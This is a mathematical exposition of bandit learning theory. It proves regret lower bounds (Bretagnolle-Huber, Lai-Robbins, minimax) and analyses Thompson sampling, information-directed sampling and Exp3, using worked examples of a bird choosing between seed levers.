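$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Each observation x multiplies the odds in favour of P over Q by P(x)/Q(x). The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor when the data come from P. For a lever that gives seeds with probability 0.5, compared with one that gives them with probability 0.8, it is about 0.223 per pull. After 20 pulls the total is about 4.5, which corresponds to odds of nearly 90 to 1. The divergence isn't symmetric (the reverse comparison gives 0.193), and it is infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out, since one such outcome proves that the data don't come from Q. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by d, it is d²/2. Halving the difference therefore quarters the evidence per pull, which is where the 1/Δ² comes from.

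The proof needs two facts about this quantity. The *divergence decomposition* gives the total evidence in a whole run. Let ν and ν′ be two bandits with reward distributions $P_i$ and $P_i'$, and let the same policy π play both. The probability in ν of a complete record of actions and rewards is

$$\mathbb P_\nu(a_1,r_1,\dots,a_T,r_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid\text{past})\,P_{a_t}(r_t).$$

In the ratio of this to the probability in ν′, the policy's factors cancel. The logarithm of what remains is a sum with one term per round, and a pull of arm i contributes $D(P_i\|P_i')$ on average. Hence

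$$D(\mathbb P_\nu\,\|\,\mathbb P_{\nu'})=\sum_i\mathbb E_\nu[N_i(T)]\;D(P_i\,\|\,P_i').$$

The expected number of pulls is taken under ν. If the bandits differ only in arm i, only that arm's term in the sum is nonzero, so a policy that seldom pulls arm i in ν sees almost the same data in both bandits.

The *Bretagnolle-Huber inequality* turns small divergence into unavoidable error. For any event A, with complement $A^c$,

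$$P(A)+Q(A^c)\ge\tfrac12\,e^{-D(P\|Q)}.$$

If A is the event that a test decides for Q, the left-hand side adds up the test's two error probabilities. The proof is a chain of three steps, with p and q short for P(x) and Q(x):

$$P(A)+Q(A^c)\;\ge\;\sum_x\min(p,q)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\sum_x\sqrt{pq}\Big)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-D(P\|Q)}.$$

Each x lies either in A, where it contributes p, or outside it, where it contributes q, so the sum of the minima is a lower bound. For the middle step, write $\sqrt{pq}$ as $\sqrt{\min(p,q)}\sqrt{\max(p,q)}$ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, noting that the maxima add up to at most 2. Finally, $\sum\sqrt{pq}$ is the expected value of $\sqrt{q/p}$ under P, and by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is at least $-D(P\|Q)/2$. (The same sum defines the Hellinger distance, which the DEC uses in place of KL divergence.)

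### The two-armed case in full

Two bandits, ν and ν′, each have two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. In ν the means are Δ and 0, so arm 1 is better. In ν′ they are Δ and 2Δ, so arm 2 is better. Each pull of the wrong arm adds Δ to the expected regret in either bandit.

Let A be the event that the learner pulls arm 1 in at most half of the T rounds. If A happens in ν, the learner loses at least TΔ/2. If A fails in ν′, it also loses at least TΔ/2. So the two regrets satisfy

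$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu)+\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu')\ge\frac{T\Delta}{2}\big(\mathbb P_\nu(A)+\mathbb P_{\nu'}(A^c)\big)\ge\frac{T\Delta}{4}\,e^{-D(\mathbb P_\nu\|\mathbb P_{\nu'})}.$$

Only arm 2 differs, and its two distributions have divergence (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ². The learner can't pull it more than T times, so the total divergence is at most 2TΔ², and the sum of the regrets is at least

$$\frac{T\Delta}{4}\,e^{-2T\Delta^2}.$$

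This is largest at Δ = 1/(2√T), where the exponent is −1/2 and the value is about 0.076√T. At least one of the two regrets is therefore 0.038√T or more. The argument assumes nothing about π, which may randomise, know T and even know that the bandit is either ν or ν′. For example, the policy "always pull arm 1" has no regret in ν but regret 0.5√T in ν′.

The pair of bandits depends on the horizon T, because the two are chosen to be just too similar to tell apart reliably in T rounds. The gap is 0.005 at T = 10,000 and 0.0005 at T = 1,000,000. On any fixed pair, UCB's regret eventually grows only like ln T, so the √T bound doesn't describe how regret grows in any single bandit.

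### K arms, and a factor of 300

This bound doesn't grow with the number of arms, because the proof allows the learner to spend every round on the arm in question. *Information-theoretic lower bounds* (Koehler, 2026), lecture slides that follow the proof in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, gives a stronger bound. The proof runs a fixed policy on a bandit $\nu_0$ in which each of the K arms gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. The expected numbers of pulls add up to T, so some arm j gets at most T/K pulls in expectation. A second bandit $\nu_j$ is the same except that arm j gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. Each pull of arm j adds at most 8ε² to the divergence between the two bandits for ε up to 1/4, so the total is at most 8ε²T/K, which equals 1/4 if $\varepsilon=\sqrt{K/(32T)}$.

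By Markov's inequality, the learner in $\nu_0$ pulls arm j more than 4T/K times with probability at most 1/4. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then implies that in $\nu_j$ the learner pulls arm j at most 4T/K times with probability at least $\frac12e^{-1/4}-\frac14$, or about 0.14. When this happens and there are eight or more arms, the learner spends at least half of the rounds on arms that are worse by ε. The regret in $\nu_j$ is therefore at least about 0.012√(KT).

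More careful versions improve the constant. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give the standard form for rewards in [0,1]: for every policy, some bandit has

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\ge\tfrac1{20}\min\big(\sqrt{KT},\,T\big).$$

This is a *minimax* lower bound, meaning a lower bound on the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. Kosoy cites it for rewards of −1 and +1, which doubles the constant to 1/10, but leaves out the cap at T. Without the cap, the statement is false when K exceeds 400T, because regret can't be more than 2 per round. Nobody would use the bound with so few rounds per arm, though.

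With 10 arms and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 158. The gap-free upper bound for UCB, $4\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3K$, is about 47,000, roughly 300 times as much. The best achievable worst-case regret lies between the two, because the first is a lower bound on every policy's worst-case regret and the second is an upper bound on UCB's. The ratio therefore doesn't show that UCB's regret is 300 times larger than necessary, and an algorithm that guarantees 158 may not exist.

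Most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from the constants 4 and 1/20 in the proofs, which contribute a factor of 80, while the logarithm contributes a factor of only 3.7. The one-sided argument for robust bandits already replaces the 4 with 1, which lowers the upper bound to about 11,800. The lower bound can also be raised in the two-armed case, from 0.076√T to 0.125√T, by replacing the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality with Pinsker's, $P(A)+Q(A^c)\ge1-\sqrt{D(P\|Q)/2}$. Pinsker's inequality is stronger when the divergence is small, and using it doesn't require changing the bandits or the policy.

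The two bounds do settle the rate. If T grows a hundredfold, the lower bound rises by a factor of 10 and the upper bound by about 11.5. A variant of UCB without the logarithm, called MOSS in the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), matches the lower bound's rate exactly.

The lower bound carries over to robust bandits if the class of robust models includes every ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, represented by one-member credal sets. In that case, no policy can have worst-case robust regret below √(KT)/20 once T is at least K.

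### The logarithmic bound of Lai and Robbins

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins asked how little regret a good policy can have on a *given* bandit. Without a restriction on policies the answer is zero, because always pulling arm 1 gives zero regret on any bandit where arm 1 is best. They therefore required that, on every bandit in the class, the expected number of pulls of each suboptimal arm grow more slowly than any positive power of T. This condition is now usually called *consistency*. UCB meets it because it pulls each suboptimal arm about ln T times, but the bird that always stops exploring after 20 trials per lever does not.

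For arms that pay 0 or 1, write kl(p, q) for the divergence between payment probabilities p and q. The theorem says that every consistent policy satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{\ln T}\ge\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}.$$

The tools from the two-armed case prove it in a few lines. Take a suboptimal arm i, and let ν′ be the bandit in which its probability rises to some μ′ slightly above μ*, so that arm i becomes the best. Let A be the event that the learner pulls arm i in more than half of the rounds. A consistent policy makes A unlikely in ν and likely in ν′. By Markov's inequality, for any a > 0 and large enough T, the probabilities $\mathbb P_\nu(A)$ and $\mathbb P_{\nu'}(A^c)$ are each below $T^{a-1}$. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality and the divergence decomposition then give

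$$2T^{a-1}\ge\tfrac12\exp\!\big(-\mathbb E_\nu[N_i(T)]\,\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu')\big),$$

and taking logarithms,

$$\mathbb E_\nu[N_i(T)]\ge\frac{(1-a)\ln T-\ln4}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu')}.$$

We divide by ln T, let T grow, and then let a go to 0 and μ′ decrease to μ*. Multiplying by the gaps and summing over the arms gives the theorem. Consistency requires the policy to do well in ν′ as well as in ν, so it has to keep pulling arm i in ν, even though each pull there adds regret.

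For the bird with levers at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is about 2.07, while the coefficient of ln T in UCB's gap-dependent bound is 20. As before, the difference is partly because UCB's bound is loose. The survey reports an analysis by Garivier and Cappé that, for the same width of confidence interval, reduces UCB's leading term from 4 ln T/Δ to ln T/Δ for each arm. An algorithm called KL-UCB, which builds its intervals from KL divergence, can get arbitrarily close to Lai and Robbins's constant.

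The theorem applies only in the limit, so its formula can exceed the actual regret at a finite horizon. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a randomised learning algorithm, on six arms with payment probabilities from 0.005 to 0.05. Its regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed well below the formula throughout. The theorem's sum for these six arms is about 16.3, so after 100 rounds the formula $16.3\ln T$ gives 75, whereas a learner that pulled the worst arm every time would have lost 4.5. The formula doesn't fall below that worst possible loss until about round 2,900, so the regret had to be below the formula early on.

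For short horizons, Garivier and colleagues prove a different bound for any policy that pulls the best arm at least as often as random choice would. Until T reaches 1/(8 kl(μᵢ, μ*)), such a policy must pull arm i at least T/(2K) times on average, half as often as random choice would. For the second-best of the six arms, this linear phase lasts for about 110 rounds. A transition follows, and then the logarithmic phase, which Garivier and colleagues warn may not be reached in applications, especially with many arms.

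### Reading a claim of unavoidable loss

Garivier and colleagues sort lower bounds by what they quantify over. A minimax bound has the form "for every policy there is a bandit", and the bandit may depend on the policy and on T. In the K-armed proof it depends on both, since the proof improves the arm that the policy neglects. So an agent's regret in its actual environment may be far below √(KT)/20, or even zero. The Lai-Robbins bound holds for every bandit in the class, but only for consistent policies and as T goes to infinity.

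*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies arms with hidden states that change over time. It uses the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality to prove its worst-case bound and a different change-of-measure inequality to prove its bound on individual environments.

Lower bounds for general classes usually take the minimax form. Glasgow and Rakhlin (2023) prove in *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* that, under conditions on the size of the DEC, every algorithm has regret per round close to the class's DEC on at least one model in the class. (Their γ is the fraction of the best reward used as the benchmark, not a discount factor.) The negative half of claim (c) has the same form, so an algorithm may still do well on most of a class that the claim rules out.

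Regret bounds also depend on the class of bandits. A minimax lower bound for one class also holds for any larger class, because the hard bandits are still in it, and an upper bound also holds for any smaller class. Restricting the class can remove the Lai-Robbins lower bound but leave the √T bound. For example, Garivier and colleagues note that if the learner knows the best mean μ* in advance, regret on each bandit can stay bounded as T grows. The Lai-Robbins argument fails here because raising the mean of arm i above μ* produces a bandit outside the class. The √T bound still holds because two normal arms with means (Δ, 0) and the same arms swapped have the same best mean, so both bandits are in the class with μ* = Δ. At Δ = 1/√T, the two-armed argument gives a lower bound of about 0.15√T on the sum of their regrets.

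A lower bound of order √T is compatible with learnability, since √T/T goes to zero. Only a lower bound proportional to T rules out learning. Under the weaker definition, which lets the learning speed differ between environments in the class, that bound must also hold for a fixed environment.

Averaging over a prior doesn't avoid √T either. The proof bounds the sum of the regrets on ν and ν′, so a learner that gives each a prior weight of ½ has an average regret of at least 0.038√T, even if it is Bayes-optimal. The pair again changes with the horizon. If the prior is instead on two fixed bandits with different best arms, the average regret of a Bayes-optimal learner grows no faster than ln T, because UCB achieves that rate and the Bayes-optimal policy can't do worse on average.

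## Thompson sampling and Bayesian regret

Bayes-optimal policies are usually infeasible to compute, because the learner would have to plan for everything it might later observe. In 1933 William R. Thompson proposed a rule that uses a prior but needs much less computation. He proposed it for deciding which of two treatments to give each patient in a clinical trial. The learner draws one model at random from its *posterior*, which is the prior updated on the data, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. After seeing the result, it updates the posterior and draws again. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers largely ignored the rule until two articles around 2010 showed how well it worked in experiments.

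### A few rounds with two levers

Suppose the bird has only levers 1 and 2, with seed probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, which it does not know. It starts with a uniform prior over [0,1] for each. After s pulls with seeds and f pulls without, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into the *beta distribution* Beta(s+1, f+1), which has mean (s+1)/(s+f+2) and narrows as data come in. In each round the bird draws one number from each lever's distribution and steps on the lever with the larger number. A run might begin like this:

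| Round | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Chance that lever 1 is better | Numbers drawn | Lever pulled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.42, 0.71 | 2 | seeds |
| 2 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,1) | 0.33 | 0.35, 0.66 | 2 | nothing |
| 3 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.81, 0.48 | 1 | seeds |
| 4 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(2,2) | 0.70 | 0.74, 0.55 | 1 | seeds |
| 5 | Beta(3,1) | Beta(2,2) | 0.80 | | | |

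The chances in the fourth column come from the two distributions. In round 4, lever 1's draw has density 2x, and lever 2's draw is below x with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the chance that lever 1's draw is higher is $\int_0^1 2x(3x^2-2x^3)\,dx=0.7$. If the bird drew simulated rewards instead of seed probabilities, it would keep choosing lever 2 some of the time even after it knew both probabilities exactly.

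Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with a greedy learner, which always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. Suppose arm A has given 600 rewards in 1,000 pulls, arm B 400 in 1,000 and arm C two in five. The greedy learner will probably keep pulling A. Thompson sampling pulls A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B practically never, so it explores only arms that could plausibly be the best. In 10,000 simulated runs with arms whose reward probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the greedy learner sometimes got stuck on a worse arm, while Thompson sampling almost always pulled the best arm by round 1,000.

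### The sampled arm and the best arm

Let θ* be the true model, $\hat\theta_t$ the model the learner draws in round t, and α(θ) the best arm in model θ. The learner pulls $a_t=\alpha(\hat\theta_t)$, and the optimal arm is $A^*=\alpha(\theta^*)$. If the environment really comes from the prior, the posterior is the distribution of θ* given the history $h_t$. The learner draws $\hat\theta_t$ from that same distribution, so applying α to both gives

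$$\mathbb P(a_t=i\mid h_t)=\mathbb P(A^*=i\mid h_t)\qquad\text{for every arm } i.$$

Given the history, the arm that Thompson sampling chooses and the optimal arm have the same distribution, but they may be different arms. In round 5 the bird pulls lever 1 with probability 0.8, and lever 1 is the better lever with probability 0.8. These events are independent given the history, so the bird picks the better lever with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

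This identity is enough to carry UCB's analysis over to Thompson sampling. Let $U_t(i)$ be any score that depends only on the history. Then $U_t(a_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expected value, and

$$\mathbb E[\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{a_t}]=\mathbb E[\mu_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)]+\mathbb E[U_t(a_t)-\mu_{a_t}].$$

Let $U_t$ be the UCB score, capped at 1. While the confidence intervals hold, the first term on the right is at most zero and the second is at most twice the radius of the arm pulled. Summing over rounds gives a bound of $4\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ plus a multiple of $K$, which has the same leading term as UCB's bound. The scores appear only in the proof, so the learner never computes them. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy used this connection to UCB in 2013 to bound the Bayesian regret for any prior over bounded rewards.

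### Regret per unit of information

A second proof does without confidence intervals and gives a smaller bound. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, compare the regret of each round with what the learner finds out in it. They measure the learner's uncertainty about the best arm by its *entropy*,

$$H(A^*)=-\sum_i \mathbb P(A^*=i)\ln\mathbb P(A^*=i).$$

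The entropy is zero if the learner is certain which arm is best, and ln K if all K arms are equally likely to be best. For ten equally likely arms, it is 2.30. If one arm is best with probability 0.91 and each of the other nine with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.50.

Let $\rho_t$ be the expected regret of round t given the history, and let $I_t$ be the amount by which the learner expects the entropy of A* to fall when it sees that round's reward. The *information ratio* is

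$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\rho_t^2}{I_t}.$$

If Γ is an upper bound on this ratio in every round, a learner can lose a lot in a round only if it expects to find out a lot about which arm is best. There is only so much to find out, which limits the total:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\rho_t\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\Gamma_tI_t}\Big]\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,T\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T I_t\Big]}\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

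The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. The second holds because the entropy starts at H(A*) and cannot go below zero, so its expected decreases sum to at most H(A*).

It remains to find Γ. Write $\alpha_i$ for the posterior probability that arm i is best, which by the identity is also the probability that the learner pulls it. Write $m_i$ for the reward the learner expects from arm i, and $m_{i|j}$ for the reward it would expect from arm i if it knew that arm j was best. Let $P_i$ and $P_{i|j}$ be the corresponding reward distributions. Then

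$$\rho_t=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(m_{i|i}-m_i),\qquad I_t=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,D(P_{i|j}\,\|\,P_i).$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the means of two distributions on [0,1] differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between them. Hence

$$\rho_t^2\le K\sum_i\alpha_i^2(m_{i|i}-m_i)^2\le K\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j(m_{i|j}-m_i)^2\le\frac K2\,I_t .$$

The first step uses Cauchy-Schwarz again, and the second adds the terms with i ≠ j, none of which is negative. So Γ is at most K/2. In the bird's first round, the expected regret is 1/6 and the expected information is 0.057, so the ratio is (1/6)²/0.057 ≈ 0.49, below the limit of 1 for two arms.

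The Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is therefore at most $\sqrt{K\,H(A^*)\,T/2}$. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and a uniform prior, this is about 339. With the prior under which one arm is optimal with probability 0.91, it is about 158. UCB's bound for the same K and T has a leading term of about 3,840, but it holds in every environment, not only on average over the prior. The bound of 339 also applies to the Bayesian regret of a Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform prior.

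Russo and Van Roy also cite a bound by Bubeck and Liu of 14√(KT), which has no logarithm. Its order is the best possible, because the lower bound of √(KT)/20 also holds for Bayesian regret under some prior. The entropy bound is still smaller unless ln K exceeds 392, which takes more than $10^{170}$ arms, so in practice the constant matters more than the logarithm.

The K/2 limit holds even if pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most 1/2 if the learner sees every arm's reward after each pull, and at most D/2 in a linear bandit with D dimensions. In a ten-dimensional linear bandit with 1,000 arms, each equally likely to be the best, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 588, compared with about 5,880 using K/2. With infinitely many arms the entropy can be infinite, but the learner does not need to know the best arm exactly. *An Information-Theoretic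 Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) replaces the true model with a "blurry" version that takes much less information to learn.

The bound gives no information when T is below about (K ln K)/2, which is 3,450 rounds for 1,000 arms. Thompson sampling is wasteful over short horizons. With 1,000 arms, uniform priors and 100 rounds, it uses nearly all its pulls on arms it has never tried, because the highest sample among so many untried arms almost always exceeds the samples for the tried ones. It would collect more reward by settling on a good arm early. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) proposes a variant that looks only for an arm close enough to the best. The same problem arises with a discount factor well below 1.

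### Paying for information

The inequality with Γ, H(A*) and T holds for any policy, with that policy's own information ratio. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, therefore define a rule that minimises the ratio. In each round, it picks the probability distribution over arms with the smallest squared expected regret per unit of expected information. Thompson sampling's distribution is one of the candidates, so the rule's ratio is never larger than Thompson sampling's, and every bound above carries over.

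Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which information-directed sampling has much lower regret than Thompson sampling. There are k ordinary arms, exactly one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good arm, so one pull of it identifies the good arm. Since the extra arm never pays more than ½, it is never the best arm, and neither Thompson sampling nor UCB ever pulls it. For k = 100, Thompson sampling tries the ordinary arms in random order and has an average regret of 49.5. In the first round, an ordinary arm has a ratio of 17.5 (regret 0.99, information 0.056) and the extra arm has a ratio of 0.21 (regret 0.97, information 4.6), so information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once and has a total regret of 0.97.

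Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a problem of this kind in which the learner must find out what a person wants. Arm i produces outcome 1 with probability $\varphi_i$ and otherwise outcome 0. The person has a preference $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 for that arm, and the reward is $\theta_i$ after outcome 1 and $1-\theta_i$ after outcome 0. The learner sees outcomes but never rewards. It can ask the person about an arm and get a yes with probability $\theta_i$, but each question gives a reward of −1. Every unknown parameter has a uniform prior.

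Asking is never the best action, so Thompson sampling never asks. Its beliefs about the $\theta_i$ therefore stay uniform, and under those beliefs every arm has an expected reward of exactly ½, whatever the learner finds out about outcomes. The best arm's true mean reward is higher, so the regret grows in proportion to T. Jeon and Van Roy reach this conclusion through a lemma that Thompson sampling always picks among the arms uniformly at random. The linear regret doesn't depend on that lemma, which is false with three or more arms because an arm that the learner knows to have $\varphi_i$ near ½ has a true mean reward of about ½ and is less likely than the others to be the best.

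Information-directed sampling has a proven regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. With 16 arms and 16 questions, this bound drops below the trivial bound of 2T only after about 1.1 billion rounds. In simulations averaged over ten random problems of that size, regret grew roughly like √T, which is conjectured to be the true rate. Policies that first tried every action 100 or 500 times and then committed to one still missed the best arm in many cases.

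### What an average leaves open

The bound of 339 is an average over environments drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, the environments in which Thompson sampling's regret exceeds 3,390 have a total prior weight of at most 0.1, but the bird may live in one of them. We can't bound the regret in a particular environment by dividing the average by that environment's prior weight, because a uniform prior over ten probabilities gives each environment weight zero.

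A prior can also rule out the truth. Suppose the bird knows that lever 1 pays with probability 0.5 and is sure that lever 2 pays with probability 0.2 or 0.4, when in fact it pays with probability 0.8. Lever 1 is the best lever in every model the bird considers, so Thompson sampling never tries lever 2 and loses 0.3 a round for ever. The entropy of A* is zero, so the theorem correctly gives a Bayesian regret of zero. Milder errors in the prior can add little regret. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items, most of which hardly anyone clicks on. Its total regret was about 72 with the correct prior and about 82 with a uniform one.

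Bayes' rule needs a single probability for each observation under each hypothesis, but a robust model may give only a range, such as [0.3, 1] for a lever.

Agrawal and Goyal partly closed the gap between average and worst case for ordinary bandits by proving that Thompson sampling with uniform priors has regret of order √(KT ln T) in every bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. Their proof can't use the identity, because A* isn't random in a fixed environment. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the theorem and describes how to extend the algorithm to rewards anywhere in [0,1]. After a reward of 0.7, for example, the learner records a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. This extension also covers bandits in which nature may change an arm's reward distribution but not its conditional mean, since the recorded successes then behave exactly like those of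 an ordinary arm. It doesn't cover credal sets that let the mean vary.

*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which the minimax regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. If that regret is low, some policy has low regret in every environment, but the result doesn't show that Thompson sampling with a given prior is such a policy.

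### Posterior sampling with states

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the learner's actions affect an observable state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the learner returns to a starting state after every L steps. Thompson's rule becomes *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, in which the learner keeps a posterior over MDPs. For each state and action, it counts how often each next state has followed. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution over the next-state probabilities, which generalises the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one MDP from the posterior, computes the optimal policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends.

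Drawing a new MDP at every step can make learning exponentially slower. Russo and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the learner starts in the middle, N steps from either end. Only one end gives a reward, and the learner knows everything except which. If each episode lasts N steps and the learner draws a new MDP at every step, it moves left and right at random until it first reaches an end and learns where the reward is. It reaches an end with probability $2^{1-N}$ per episode, so for N = 20 this takes about 524,000 episodes on average. A learner that draws once per episode walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is in a single episode. In environments without episodes, it is unclear how long the learner should keep each draw, and this becomes a central question for Thompson sampling in general environments.

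An episode works like one round of a bandit whose arms are policies. The identity still holds, so the policy the learner draws has the same distribution as the optimal one. But with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps there are $K = 2^{50}$ policies, which makes the K/2 bound on the information ratio useless, even though the entropy of the optimal policy is at most 50 ln 2, or about 35. A useful Bayesian bound has to use the fact that different policies visit the same states, so data from one policy are informative about others.

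Worst-case bounds are harder still because, as in bandits, the identity no longer helps once the MDP is fixed. Bongole and colleagues use runs of Thompson sampling to bound the minimax regret of finite-horizon MDPs, but their bound uses the least favourable prior, and the policy that achieves it need not be Thompson sampling. In 2017 Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia proved a worst-case bound of order √T for a modified rule. It draws several transition models for each state and action and acts on the most favourable combination, which adds some of UCB's optimism to the sampling. Their proof does not cover the original rule, which draws a single model.

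## Exp3 and learning against an adversary

UCB and Thompson sampling use an arm's past rewards to predict its future ones. This fails in the rigged casino described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. In each round t, the casino's owner, or *adversary*, chooses a reward $g_{i,t}$ in [0,1] for each machine, or arm, i. The learner pulls an arm $a_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and all its past pulls, but it sets the rewards before the learner draws its next arm.

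Since an arm no longer has a fixed expected reward, the benchmark becomes the total of the best fixed arm *in hindsight*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_i\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T g_{i,t}-\sum_{t=1}^T g_{a_t,t}\Big].$$

If the adversary draws each arm's rewards from a fixed distribution, the regret is that of a stochastic bandit, so the lower bound of √(KT)/20 still applies.

A deterministic policy can't do well here, because the adversary can predict its next choice. With two levers, the adversary puts 0 on the lever the bird is about to step on and 1 on the other. The bird earns nothing, while the two levers' totals add up to T, so the better lever's total is at least T/2. UCB is deterministic, so its regret against this adversary is at least T/2. Its robust regret is still low, because the maximin value is 0 if any lever can give nothing in any round. A bird that flips a fair coin in each round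 earns T/2 on average against any adversary that puts 1 on one lever and 0 on the other.

### The algorithm

Exp3 stands for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced it, and it is easiest to describe with losses $\ell_{i,t}=1-g_{i,t}$, which leave the regret unchanged. In round t the learner draws arm i with probability $p_{i,t}$, and it then estimates the loss of every arm, including those it didn't pull:

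$$\hat\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}\ \text{ if } a_t=i,\qquad \hat\ell_{i,t}=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is an *importance-weighted* estimate. If the learner pulls an arm with probability 0.2 and the arm's loss is 0.6, the estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. Any single estimate may be far off, but the average is right for every arm. The learner adds up the estimates for each arm to get $\hat L_{i,t}$ and sets

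$$p_{i,t+1}=\frac{e^{-\eta\hat L_{i,t}}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta\hat L_{k,t}}},$$

where the *learning rate* η > 0 controls how strongly it reacts to losses.

With three levers and 1,000 rounds, a good learning rate is about 0.027. The bird starts with probability 1/3 on each lever. If it steps on lever 2 and gets nothing, the estimated loss is 3, and lever 2's probability falls to 0.316 while the others rise to 0.342. If it gets seeds, all the estimated losses are zero and the probabilities stay the same. A lever's estimated total loss can rise only when the bird steps on it, so a neglected lever regains probability whenever another lever gives nothing. The original version of Exp3 also mixed in some uniform random exploration, which later turned out to be unnecessary.

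### The proof

The proof follows the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta\hat L_{i,t}}$, which starts at $W_0=K$. This kind of quantity is called a *potential*. If the learner's losses are high, $W_t$ shrinks quickly, but it can never be smaller than the weight of any one arm. Since $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ for x ≥ 0,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{i,t}}\le1-\eta\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}^2 .$$

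Now take logarithms, use ln(1 + x) ≤ x, and sum over the rounds. For any arm k, $\ln W_T\ge-\eta\hat L_{k,T}$, so

$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}-\hat L_{k,T}\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_t\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}^2 .$$

It remains to take expected values. The inner sum on the left is the loss the learner actually had in round t, because the probability cancels, and $\hat L_{k,T}$ has the same expected value as arm k's true total loss. On the right, the sum over i is at most $1/p_{a_t,t}$, which has expected value $\sum_i p_{i,t}\cdot1/p_{i,t}=K$. So the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta+\eta KT/2$, and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ gives

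$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 679. The corresponding bound for UCB has a leading term of 3,840, although it covers only stochastic bandits. If the number of rounds T isn't known in advance, Exp3 can lower its learning rate as it goes, which makes its bound √2 times larger.

Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm by replacing the exponential with a power function. Their bound of 2√(2KT) is smaller than Exp3's only if there are at least 55 arms. Unlike UCB, Exp3 has no logarithmic bound for large gaps, because an adversary can change the gaps. The SAO algorithm gets both kinds of guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing in advance whether the bandit is stochastic or adversarial.

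The bound applies to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, and a single run can be much worse. Estimates of size $1/p_{i,t}$ vary widely when the probability is small. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) notes that Exp3 can have regret proportional to T with constant probability. The variant Exp3.P adds a small bonus to each estimated reward and keeps some uniform exploration. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 4,280 with probability 0.99.

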